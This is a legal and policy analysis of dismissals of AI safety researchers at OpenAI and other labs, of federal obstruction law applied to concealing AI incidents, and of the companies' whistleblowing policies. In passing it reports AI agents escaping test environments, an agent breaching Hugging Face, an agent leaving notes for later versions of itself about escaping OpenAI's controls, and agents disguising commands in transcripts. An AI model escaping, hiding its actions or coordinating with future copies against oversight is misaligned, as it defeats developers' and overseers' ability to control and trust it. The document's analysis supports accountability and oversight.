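OpenAI could resolve most of the unknowns from its own files. Evidence of whether it treated employees equally would probably be the most revealing. The Journal reported that the security team called in employees besides the three, so OpenAI knows whether any of those others had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs.

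Suppose, as an illustration, that ten employees had used disappearing messages with outside researchers, and that the company dismissed only the three who had pressed for more outside oversight. If it had picked three of the ten at random, the chance of picking those three would be 1 in 120. Their selection would therefore be strong evidence against the company, unless their messages were worse than the others'. If it had dismissed all ten, there would be much less reason to suspect that it had targeted those three for seeking oversight.

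The timing of the dismissals is less useful for testing OpenAI's stated reason than it seems. OpenAI dismissed the researchers about a month after METR published its report, but only about a week after checking their phones. The dismissals couldn't have stopped METR's completed inquiry, but they could have affected later ones, since Korbak knew what METR had asked for and where the records were.

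Korbak has said who delivered the news, but not who made the decision. It isn't publicly known whether anyone he had argued with about METR's access took part in it.

On this evidence, nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence that the stated reasons were pretexts. The lack of a written explanation and the gap between the two explanations of Wang's case both count against the company. One good document from either side would change my assessment, such as a dated authorization for Balesni or a log showing that Wang had read dozens of the executive's messages.

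Even if the researchers proved that the stated reason was a pretext, they might still lose a lawsuit, because California's whistleblower statutes don't cover disclosures to outside evaluators. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, thought the law probably shouldn't protect them. The researchers would therefore have to rely on what they said internally. Balesni's discussion with a board member is the most promising basis for a claim, but his proposal, like Korbak's argument for giving METR more access, looks like a policy disagreement unless it came with a report of a violation or a catastrophic danger.

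### Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 raises similar questions. He says he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to protect model weights and research secrets from foreign spies, particularly China's. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and human resources officially warned him for doing so. He also says the company questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty before dismissing him.

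OpenAI's main official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers about six months earlier, and he describes such sharing as normal practice. He also says OpenAI told him it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning because of the security memo. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims.

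If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he could have had a good claim even if the leak was a genuine reason for his dismissal, provided that a law protected the memo. The memo would have been a clear contributing factor, because without it he would have received only a warning. OpenAI would also need to explain the six-month delay, unless it had only just discovered the leaked document.

Mowshowitz suspects that Aschenbrenner's dismissal influenced the later ones. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly why it fired him, and this made the company look worse. A lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should say less next time. That would be understandable, but saying less makes it hard to tell an honest dismissal from a dishonest one.

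Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president, led OpenAI's product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the company had dismissed her in January after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false". She had earlier opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT, partly because she doubted OpenAI could keep teenagers away from the content. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

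Her case differs because the stated reason had nothing to do with how she handled information or raised her concern. Someone who opposes a product can still face a discrimination complaint, and the colleague who made the complaint could sue a company that ignored it. The allegation is specific enough to test. A reviewer would want to see the complaint, the evidence, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of the same thing. It isn't publicly known who investigated the complaint or what they found.

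Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, sees a pattern of vague explanations that the company expects people to forget. He may be right, but the public hears mainly about the dismissals that involve safety. OpenAI presumably dismisses other people for mishandling data or mistreating colleagues, and unless we know how often, it's hard to tell whether critics of its safety record are more likely to lose their jobs.

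### How a justified dismissal can silence others

Colleagues react to what they believe about a dismissal, and they usually know less about it than the company does. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI thinks it 80% likely that her employer had a good reason for dismissing Korbak. Even if OpenAI was entirely right about Korbak, her remaining doubt may be enough to stop her from answering a question from METR, because she gains little personally by answering and could lose her salary and unvested shares.

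Vague reasons make this worse. If OpenAI had said it dismissed someone for sending a design document to an outsider, other employees would know not to do that. They can't tell from "breach of trust" what to avoid, so a cautious employee may stop talking to outsiders at all. Without discussing anyone's conduct, a company can limit the damage by publishing the rule, giving examples of what it permits, and applying it to everyone.

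The evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI is thin so far. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Those colleagues probably trusted him, but they are unnamed, and he has an interest in the dispute. Mowshowitz observed that current employees had not commented publicly on the dismissals. Either fear or a sensible reluctance to discuss a personnel matter that might end in court would explain their silence.

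In 2024, two years before these dismissals, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI had a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, and that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what those employees could publish. His claim was about pressure on publication rather than dismissals.

Some evidence also suggests that employees are still talking. In November, Axios cited more than two dozen sources for a report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Axios didn't name the employees. The report counts against the idea that the dismissals silenced everyone, but frightened people would also be likely to insist on anonymity. If employees have moved from open discussion with evaluators to anonymous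 conversations with reporters, OpenAI's leak problem may have got worse.

The directors are in a better position to find out. They could compare the number of safety reports employees made in the three months before the dismissals with the number in the three months after, and check whether fewer employees were willing to give their names. They could also ask METR whether OpenAI's staff had become slower to answer its questions. A fall in the number of reports could have other causes, such as fewer incidents, so an anonymous staff survey would help explain it.

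## Deciding whether the act is obstruction of justice

An investigator who proves that her employer lied about why it dismissed her may win damages or her job back. But to convict the executive who dismissed her of obstruction, a federal prosecutor has to prove that he meant to hinder a federal inquiry or to punish her for talking to federal investigators. Closing a safety inquiry usually isn't a crime, though people often call it obstruction.

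### Why stopping an internal inquiry is usually not obstruction

Federal obstruction law protects the government's investigations, not a company's. Several of the statutes refer to an "official proceeding", which means one before a federal court, a grand jury, Congress or a federal agency. Another protects any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. An inquiry by a company's incident team, a board committee or METR fits neither description. So if no federal body is investigating a model's escape and a vice president doesn't expect one to, he probably doesn't commit federal obstruction by stopping the company's inquiry, however dangerous the model is.

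The federal statutes don't protect state investigations either. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Anyone who destroyed records to defeat that subpoena would be liable mainly under state obstruction laws. In California, for example, it's a misdemeanor to destroy a record knowing that someone is about to produce it in an investigation authorized by law.

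Interfering with an internal inquiry can still be obstruction under federal law if the results go to the government. In 2004 former executives of the software company Computer Associates pleaded guilty to obstruction after lying to the company's own lawyers about its accounts, knowing that the lawyers would pass their answers to federal investigators. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would share a technical report on the Hugging Face breach with government authorities, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Anyone who put false findings into that report to mislead a federal agency would have risked the same charge. There is no public evidence that anyone did.

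### What each statute requires

| Section of Title 18 | What must exist | What the person does | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1505 | A pending agency proceeding or congressional inquiry | Tries to influence or impede it, corruptly or by threats | Knows of it and has an improper purpose | 5 years |
| 1512(b) | An official proceeding he foresees, or a possible report to federal law enforcement | Threatens, corruptly persuades or misleads another person | Intends to affect testimony, evidence or the report | 20 years |
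| 1512(c) | An official proceeding he foresees | Destroys or hides records, or otherwise impairs evidence | Acts corruptly, to keep the evidence from being used | 20 years |
| 1513(e) | Truthful information that someone has given to a federal law enforcement officer about a possible federal crime | Harms that person, for example by dismissing her | Intends to retaliate | 10 years |
| 1519 | A federal matter, under way or contemplated | Destroys, hides or falsifies a record | Acts knowingly, to impede or influence the matter | 20 years |

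Timing is the main difference between sections 1505 and 1512. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1730* explains that a proceeding must be pending for section 1505 to apply, but not for section 1512. An executive who expects a subpoena can therefore violate section 1512 before it arrives.

The Congressional Research Service's *Obstruction of Justice Under Federal Law* calls subsection (b) the heart of section 1512. That subsection covers pressure on other people, such as telling a researcher to "forget" a test result before she testifies. Under the Third Circuit's model jury instructions, prosecutors need not prove that the pressure led the witness to change or withhold her testimony.

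Section 1519 can apply to acts committed longer before an investigation than the other obstruction statutes can, but it covers only records and objects. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a fisherman who had undersized fish thrown overboard, because the section covers only objects that record or preserve information. Dismissing a researcher therefore can't violate section 1519, although wiping her laptop's hard drive can.

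The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Ermoian* (2013) that an FBI investigation isn't an official proceeding under section 1512. However, a grand jury proceeding is one, and subsection (b) separately forbids pressuring someone not to report a possible federal crime to federal agents.

### Arthur Andersen and Fischer

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. As an SEC inquiry approached, an Andersen lawyer and several managers reminded staff to follow the firm's document policy, which called for destroying many papers. Employees shredded documents on a large scale until the SEC's subpoenas arrived. A jury convicted the firm under section 1512(b) of corruptly persuading its staff to destroy them.

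In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the firm's conviction because of two faults in the jury instructions. The instructions let jurors convict even if the firm honestly believed it was acting lawfully, but the statute requires people to know they are doing wrong. The instructions also didn't require a link to any particular proceeding. The Court said that someone who tells staff to follow a retention policy isn't guilty if he isn't thinking of a particular proceeding where the documents might matter.

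Suppose an AI company deletes transcripts after 30 days, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry in June. Nobody committed a crime by letting the March transcripts expire on schedule. But if, the morning after an escape, a manager reminded staff of the schedule for the first time in two years because he expected the FTC to call, he would be using the same policy to destroy evidence. Prosecutors could also charge him under section 1519, which Congress passed in 2002 in response to the Enron scandal and which doesn't use the word "corruptly".

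*Fischer v. United States* (2024) narrowed the second half of section 1512(c), which punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding. Prosecutors had used it against Joseph Fischer, who entered the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, while Congress was certifying the presidential election. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that prosecutors must show the defendant impaired, or tried to impair, the availability or integrity of things used in the proceeding, such as documents, objects or testimony. The dissenting justices thought the words plainly covered any obstruction of a proceeding.

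After *Fischer*, a prosecutor can't win under section 1512(c) just by showing that a dismissal slowed an agency down. The dismissal must have damaged evidence, or the person who ordered it must have meant it to. A dismissal usually doesn't damage evidence, because the researcher remembers what she found and can still testify. Section 1505 has broader wording, and the Court did not interpret it in *Fischer*, though a defense lawyer would ask for the same limit.

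### Joseph Sullivan and the Uber breach

The most useful precedent for an AI company is the conviction of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer. According to *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), a hacker stole data on tens of thousands of Uber drivers in 2014, and the FTC began investigating the company's security. Sullivan joined Uber in 2015, helped run its response, and testified to the FTC about how it encrypted data.

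In October 2016 hackers broke in again in much the same way and took the names and license numbers of about 600,000 people. Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and his staff tracked the hackers down and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. Sullivan then approved statements telling the FTC that stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't. When a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, arrived in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

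A jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction under section 1505 and of misprision, the crime of concealing someone else's felony. He argued on appeal that the judge should have told the jurors to look for a "nexus", or link, between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the instructions already implied a link because there was only one proceeding, Sullivan knew about it, and the jurors had to find that he intended to impede it.

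The government made Sullivan's argument a little easier for future defendants to make. In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Sauer, Duva and Laing (2026) accepted that section 1505 requires a nexus and said that courts may now give juries more specific instructions about it. They argued that such an instruction wouldn't have helped Sullivan, who had said of the breach that "we can't let this get out". On June 29, the Supreme Court declined to hear his case (*Order List*, 2026).

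Sullivan had described his conduct as just doing his job. Sauer and colleagues replied that obstruction is illegal whether or not it's part of someone's job. They also argued that it evidently wasn't his job, because Uber fired him, but that argument is weak because a new chief executive fired him, and the previous one knew that the hackers had signed. Sullivan received three years of probation, but the trial judge warned that if he had a similar case tomorrow, he would send the defendant to prison "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis".

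### What carries over to an AI incident

A company under investigation for one incident takes a serious risk if it hides the next. The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents, including records of safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). If either company discovered another escape and told the FTC that its test environments were secure, it would be in a similar position to Uber.

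A manager could also describe an AI's escape as a planned test, much as Sullivan described a theft as research. In the hypothetical case of the AI agent, the vice president recorded four escapes as faults in the test environment. He could face charges under section 1519 if he knew that was false and did it to mislead the FTC, but he shouldn't if he honestly thought the environment was faulty.

Telling the chief executive about an incident is not a defense. Sullivan, who was in effect a safety investigator at Uber, pointed out that he had told the company's then chief executive about the breach. The Ninth Circuit said this disclosure didn't cover everything he had concealed and didn't help him legally. A head of safety who reports an AI system's escape to the chief executive and then signs a false statement to an agency is in the same position.

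The misprision charge probably doesn't apply when a model acts on its own. It requires a completed felony by someone else, and under current law a model isn't a person who can commit one. McKeown relied on the hackers' crime of breaking into Uber's servers as the felony. If a customer had directed the model to break into a bank, the customer would be a felon and the charge could apply.

It's also unclear how far the case applies to mere silence. Sullivan and the government agreed that Uber had a duty to tell the FTC about the second breach, and the court concluded that the jury must have found that he willfully caused Uber to break it. The court didn't decide whether an individual who has no duty to disclose can violate section 1505 by staying quiet. An AI company might have no duty to volunteer a new incident if the FTC's demand doesn't cover it. The company should ask a lawyer before relying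 on that, because a misleading answer can be a crime even when silence would not have been.

### One dismissal in four situations

In the earlier example, a researcher is halfway through investigating how a model escaped when a vice president dismisses her to stop the inquiry. The company closes her accounts that evening.

If the escape harmed nobody outside the company, and no agency is interested or likely to be, none of the five provisions applies, because there is no federal proceeding or matter for the vice president to obstruct. He has still interfered with a safety inquiry, and he may have broken an employment law if she had made a report that the law protects.

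Suppose now that the escaped model injured somebody. SB 53 gives the company 15 days to report this to California's Office of Emergency Services, and he dismisses her on the fifth day so that nobody can finish the report. This is worse, but the office isn't a federal agency, so the dismissal still isn't linked to a federal matter. That link could arise quickly, because an injury makes an FBI or FTC inquiry easy to foresee. If he deletes her notes to keep them from federal investigators, section 1519 fits well. Section 1512(b) fits well if he offers her six months' pay not to tell the FBI about a possible crime. The dismissal alone would be a poor basis for either charge.

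When an agency is already investigating, section 1505 can apply to the dismissal itself. Suppose the FTC has demanded an account of the escape, and the company needs her findings to answer. If the vice president knows about the demand and dismisses her so that the company can say it never established the cause, he may be guilty. Proving his purpose would be the hard part. He could say that he was cutting costs, and his lawyer would add that dismissing a witness is unlikely to silence her. The prosecutor could answer that the dismissal cut off her access to the logs she needed to find the cause.

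The executive must also know about the proceeding. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* relayed an unnamed source's account that the FTC took early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. An executive who did not know about those steps could not have violated section 1505 by obstructing them.

The text in FindLaw's *Obstruction of proceedings before departments, agencies, and committees* covers congressional inquiries conducted by either House or a committee. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and asked OpenAI for documents by October 1. In *United States v. Mitchell* (1989), a federal appeals court considered whether the inquiry was legitimate and within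 the committee's field, not whether the committee had formally authorized it, which weakens a possible defense that Hawley was acting alone. The letter from twenty House Democrats that Constantin reported is a request from individual members, so failing to answer it isn't obstruction.

The FTC confirmed its investigation on September 30, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), and OpenAI dismissed its three researchers at around the same time. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, as KJZZ reported, so they could be useful witnesses. The overlap is not evidence of obstruction. Nothing public suggests that whoever dismissed them was thinking about the FTC or the Senate, and the researchers have since spoken publicly.

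In the last situation, the researcher has already told the FBI what she found. Section 1513(e) is the only one of these provisions written for retaliation, and the official text on GovInfo expressly covers harm to someone's "lawful employment or livelihood". It can apply even if no proceeding exists. However, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the vice president knew she had talked to the FBI and dismissed her for it. Her information must also have been truthful and about a possible federal crime. Evidence that the company defrauded investors would concern such a crime, but a warning that the model is dangerous may not.

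The officer must be federal, so a conversation with California's Attorney General doesn't count. FTC staff may not qualify, because they mostly enforce civil law. Prosecutors have rarely used the section against employers, and a dismissed investigator can't sue under it directly. In *DeGuelle v. Camilli* (2011), a federal appeals court let an employee use such retaliation as part of a civil racketeering claim, but that claim requires a pattern of crimes, which few investigators could show.

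### What leadership must preserve

The duty to preserve evidence begins once a lawsuit or investigation is reasonably foreseeable, which may be well before anyone sends a subpoena. If an AI system escapes and reaches another company's computers, a lawsuit or investigation is foreseeable from the day the developer learns of it.

OpenAI's duty to preserve materials began no later than August 3, 2026, when fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman. They demanded that the company keep everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026), including any notes the agent had left for future versions of itself about escaping OpenAI's controls (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, also asked OpenAI to ensure that no employee faced adverse action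 for protected whistleblowing. That request doesn't create a new legal protection, but a company that ignored it would find it harder to plead ignorance.

Losing evidence through carelessness is normally a civil matter. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reported that the attorneys general threatened sanctions in their letter if litigation followed. In federal court, a judge can order measures to repair the harm when a party loses electronic records that it should have taken reasonable steps to keep. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge can tell jurors to assume they were unfavorable, or decide the case against that party.

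After an AI incident, the company should suspend automatic deletion and keep at least these records:

- The agents' transcripts and the underlying system logs. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained commands the agents had successfully disguised, according to MeriTalk, so transcripts alone may preserve a false account.
- The exact version of the model and its test environment, so that someone else can repeat the test.
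- Monitoring alerts, and records of who saw them.
- Every draft of the findings, including objections that managers rejected.
- The dismissed investigator's laptop, accounts and messages. Companies often erase a returned laptop for the next employee, and here that could destroy the best evidence.
- The documents behind the decision to dismiss her.

Keeping all this can be expensive, since a large test produces a huge number of logs. A company that can't keep everything should ask the agency to agree in writing to a narrower set before deleting anything.

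Private messaging apps are a common way to lose evidence. In *FTC v. Noland* (2021), the defendants installed Signal and turned on automatic deletion soon after learning that the FTC was investigating them. A federal court in Arizona ruled that it could presume the lost messages were unfavorable to the defendants.

This gives OpenAI a better argument about its researchers' disappearing Signal chats than the one about leaks. If any of the chats concerned the Hugging Face attack and disappeared after August 3, OpenAI may have had a duty to preserve them as evidence. But the argument depends on whether OpenAI had told staff to turn off disappearing messages, which isn't publicly known. Using disappearing messages out of habit is also very different from using them to defeat an investigation, and nobody has publicly accused the researchers of doing that.

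### What leadership must not say

Executives shouldn't tell employees to avoid federal investigators, suggest what they ought to remember, or hint that their jobs depend on complying. Section 1512(b), as published by FindLaw, covers misleading conduct as well as threats, so it's also dangerous to falsely tell an employee that her confidentiality agreement stops her from talking to the FBI.

Federal appeals courts have split on whether merely encouraging a witness to use a legal right to stay silent is "corrupt", with the Ninth Circuit more lenient than some others. A company gains little by testing the limit. A safe message to staff would be something like: "You may talk to investigators or decline, and the choice won't affect your job. If you talk, tell the truth. You may have a lawyer with you. Don't delete anything." The company can still ask employees to protect its privileged conversations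 with its lawyers.

A severance agreement can protect trade secrets, but it shouldn't pay the investigator to stay away from the government. SEC Rule 21F-17 separately forbids impeding reports of securities violations. Managers also shouldn't try to find out who has spoken to the FBI. If they learn that the investigator did and dismiss her a week later, a prosecutor will have proof that they knew, which would otherwise be hard to find.

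## Reading a company's own reporting and anti-retaliation policy

Most dismissals of safety investigators will never draw a prosecutor's interest, and many break no whistleblower law, so an investigator may have to rely on her employer's promises. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a policy that explains how staff can report a safety problem and forbids punishing them for doing so. The policies cover some people and dangers that the statutes leave out. But both companies seem to have written them for employees who come across a problem and report it, rather than for those whose job is to look for problems.

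In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) with a 13-page version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a nonprofit's regular grading of AI companies, had urged Anthropic to match OpenAI. Anthropic followed OpenAI in December 2025 with its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, which covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic gave staff a revised version in February 2026 and posted it in March. The revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something breaks the RSP.

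### Eight questions to ask

The answers for Anthropic draw on the RSP, which commits the company to a reporting process, and on *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The latter is by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company staff who want to report risks.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Staff and, it seems, research partners | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services |
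| On what subjects? | Breaches of the RSP | Breaches of law or company policy, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's AI could cause harm |
| Who investigates? | The company, "promptly"; the Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the people who can receive the report | For misconduct, usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team; for safety concerns, Compliance with subject experts |
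| What if the report accuses someone at the top? | At least one director receives a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer; the RSP has no special rule for the chief executive | OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest in misconduct cases but has no special route for senior leaders |
| Must the board hear of it? | Yes, every quarter, and promptly if a confirmed report involves a material safety risk | No, though the company may inform a board committee |
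| What counts as retaliation? | The RSP doesn't define it | Any adverse action taken because of a report or meant to deter one, including cutting someone's responsibilities or isolating her |
| What about outside reports? | Anthropic won't use non-disparagement terms to discourage public safety warnings | OpenAI protects reports to government bodies and Congress, without notice to the company |
| Who checks afterwards? | An outside reviewer, about once a year | Compliance may contact the person who reported |

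OpenAI's policy covers far more subjects than Anthropic's. A researcher at OpenAI can raise any danger from a model, while Anthropic's anonymous channel is for breaches of the RSP, which allows many things a researcher might consider dangerous. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for safety suggestions, but describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous. The informal route added in 2026 should help a researcher who isn't sure whether a worrying shortcut breaks the RSP. Before using it, she should find out whether the ban on retaliation covers questions as well as reports.

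The best provision in Anthropic's policy is the quarterly update to the board, because it includes reports that the company found unsubstantiated. An executive who wrongly rejects a report can't hide its existence from the directors. The yearly outside review is also useful, but it covers procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic investigated a report without asking whether the investigation reached the right conclusion.

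### When the accused person receives the reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, receives reports of noncompliance and also approves decisions to develop and release models. A report that a launch broke the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) may therefore concern the officer's own decision. Under the December 2025 policy, a report about the officer went to Anthropic's president. The current RSP requires at least one recipient to be a board member. It also lets staff choose an executive who doesn't report to the officer.

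This is an improvement, but Anthropic could still satisfy the rule without telling an independent director, because Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, have both sat on the board. An investigator who thinks the officer and the chief executive wrongly approved a launch should state that her report concerns the officer's conduct and ask which director will receive it.

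At OpenAI, the Compliance team runs the anonymous reporting line. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found it unclear how independent that team is of the legal department, human resources and the executives. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said the people who handle reports could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Those are strong powers, but the 2026 policy doesn't mention them, so an employee who relies on it when deciding whether to accuse an executive may not know about them.

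### Misconduct and safety concerns at OpenAI

OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, gives an update within 30 days. In some kinds of cases, it may contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask about retaliation. The 2024 policy had no time limits.

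None of these limits applies to a safety concern. Compliance reviews the concern with experts and tells the employee when the review ends. The review is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that this process "is not considered a formal investigation". Compliance may send the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance may also conclude that the right people have already decided.

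OpenAI has a good reason for the lighter process. Disagreeing about a risk isn't wrongdoing, and a compliance officer is poorly qualified to overrule biologists about a pathogen. But the same event can fall into either category, because OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern and counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct.

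Suppose a researcher at OpenAI learns on Monday, March 2 that the company has skipped a required test for a model due out on March 20. If she writes only that somebody skipped the test, Compliance can treat her report as a safety concern, which has no deadline. If she writes that a vice president knew about the requirement and ignored it, she has reported misconduct and should get an acknowledgement by March 4 and an update by April 1, though the update would come after the launch.

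She may not need to prove intent, because OpenAI counts any violation of law related to AI safety as misconduct, intentional or not. If the skipped test was part of the framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow, she should cite that law in her report. She should also ask Compliance to escalate the matter before March 20, since the misconduct process won't stop a launch by itself.

The later check for retaliation has gaps too. OpenAI's examples of qualifying cases are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace, so a report about a skipped test might not qualify. If it did, and the investigation took 30 days, the check would come 60 to 75 days after the report, which is too early to catch a bad annual review or a smaller grant of shares. A second check after a year would take OpenAI very little effort.

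AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy doesn't commit to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide them anyway, but employees can't tell from the policy whether it does.

### The person who investigates

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI reports that a model escaped its test environment. Compliance asks an evaluation researcher to read the logs, and she concludes that the engineer is right. The policy clearly protects the engineer, but it is less clear whether it also protects the researcher, whose conclusion may harm the company more than his report did.

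OpenAI bans retaliation against people who raise a concern, help someone else raise one, take part in an investigation, or refuse to take part in misconduct. The researcher didn't raise the original concern, and OpenAI says the review she worked on isn't a formal investigation. She could answer that the ban covers "an investigation", formal or not, and that she raised a concern when she reported her findings. These are decent arguments, but a company that wants honest reviews shouldn't make her rely on them.

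The 2024 policy was better on this point because it protected people who took part in "a review or investigation". In 2026 OpenAI created a special review for safety concerns but dropped the word "review" from the ban on retaliation. The omission may just be careless drafting, and OpenAI could fix it by restoring the word.

The 2024 policy was also worse because it asked staff not to conduct their own review or investigation. That makes little sense for people whose job is to investigate, and a hostile manager could have used it against them, though it is sensible advice for someone who suspects a colleague of fraud and might disturb the evidence. The main text of the 2026 policy leaves this request out.

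OpenAI also removed a 2024 rule that forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters. In its 2026 policy, the company promises to respect anonymity and explains that it can't identify anyone from the reporting line's metadata. But on a small team, other clues can reveal who made a report, and the old rule barred managers from looking for them.

In its RSP, Anthropic promises to protect "reporters" but doesn't mention the people who examine their reports. AIWI noted that the December 2025 policy describes raising RSP concerns internally as legally protected, and AIWI was still trying to establish the legal basis for this. An Anthropic researcher who finds a breach should therefore report it through the official channel, even if her team already knows about it.

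An investigator who hasn't reached a conclusion is in the weakest position at either company. OpenAI's policy requires a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. A researcher halfway through reading the logs may not believe either. California's whistleblower laws have much the same gap, so the company's policy doesn't help her where she most needs it.

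A company could protect investigation itself and still remove a careless investigator. OpenAI already excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, and the same exclusion could apply to investigators. A manager can abuse this exclusion by describing a punishment as performance management, but people who report concerns already face that risk.

### Confidentiality and outside evaluators

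Under OpenAI's policy, staff may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. The policy links to the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. However, an outside evaluator such as METR isn't one of these authorities, and OpenAI's examples of misconduct include unauthorized disclosure to third parties, mishandling restricted data and using unapproved communication channels. The policy doesn't specify what an employee assigned to work with METR is authorized to share.

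This puts her at a disadvantage in a dispute. A colleague who accuses her of telling METR too much has alleged misconduct, which can lead to a formal investigation. If she complains that the company is giving METR too little, she has probably raised a safety concern or a disagreement about policy. In its 2025 survey answers, OpenAI didn't list misleading outside evaluators among the concerns its policy explicitly covered.

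OpenAI (2026) defends its confidentiality agreements by distinguishing between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and by citing its technology's importance to US national security. This argument is fair, because nobody can take back a stolen model and an employee can usually warn an authority about a danger without making the model's design public. Confidentiality also helps evaluators, because companies would let them see much less without it.

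But the need for secrecy justifies only strict rules. A strict rule could name the people an investigator may talk to, the app she must use and the material she may share. A vague rule lets her manager decide after a conversation whether it was authorized. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had at least eight months' notice that the company regarded the use of unapproved channels as misconduct. That notice helps the company's case a little, but the policy doesn't list the approved channels or make clear what the researchers could tell METR. An investigator should get written permission before the first conversation.

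### What other developers publish

By January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. Google's code of conduct tells employees and contractors where to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute.

An employee should also read her contract, which may restrict what the code seems to allow. In October 2026 some of Google DeepMind's British staff discovered that their contracts banned them for life from criticizing the company. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had just resigned, said the clause had no exemption for whistleblowing. He said he had raised this formally in September and nothing had changed.

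On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also stopped applying it to new employees after they leave, but it hasn't changed existing contracts. A spokesperson quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* said the company had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. But as one employee pointed out, an unenforceable clause can still intimidate people, and removing it from every contract would be better than promising not to use it.

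Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that the public can't obtain. Meta has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her memoir about the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

xAI described its policy in the July 2025 survey, and it was weak. Only current employees had full protection. They could report to human resources or a public authority but not anonymously, and nobody could investigate without management's approval. Devin Kim, the engineer now suing xAI, says he sent his August 2025 report to the legal department, which wasn't on xAI's list of recipients. That wouldn't defeat his claim under California law, but it shows how easily an employee can miss the official channel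 when few people know what it is. If xAI still bans anonymous reports, it probably violates SB 53.

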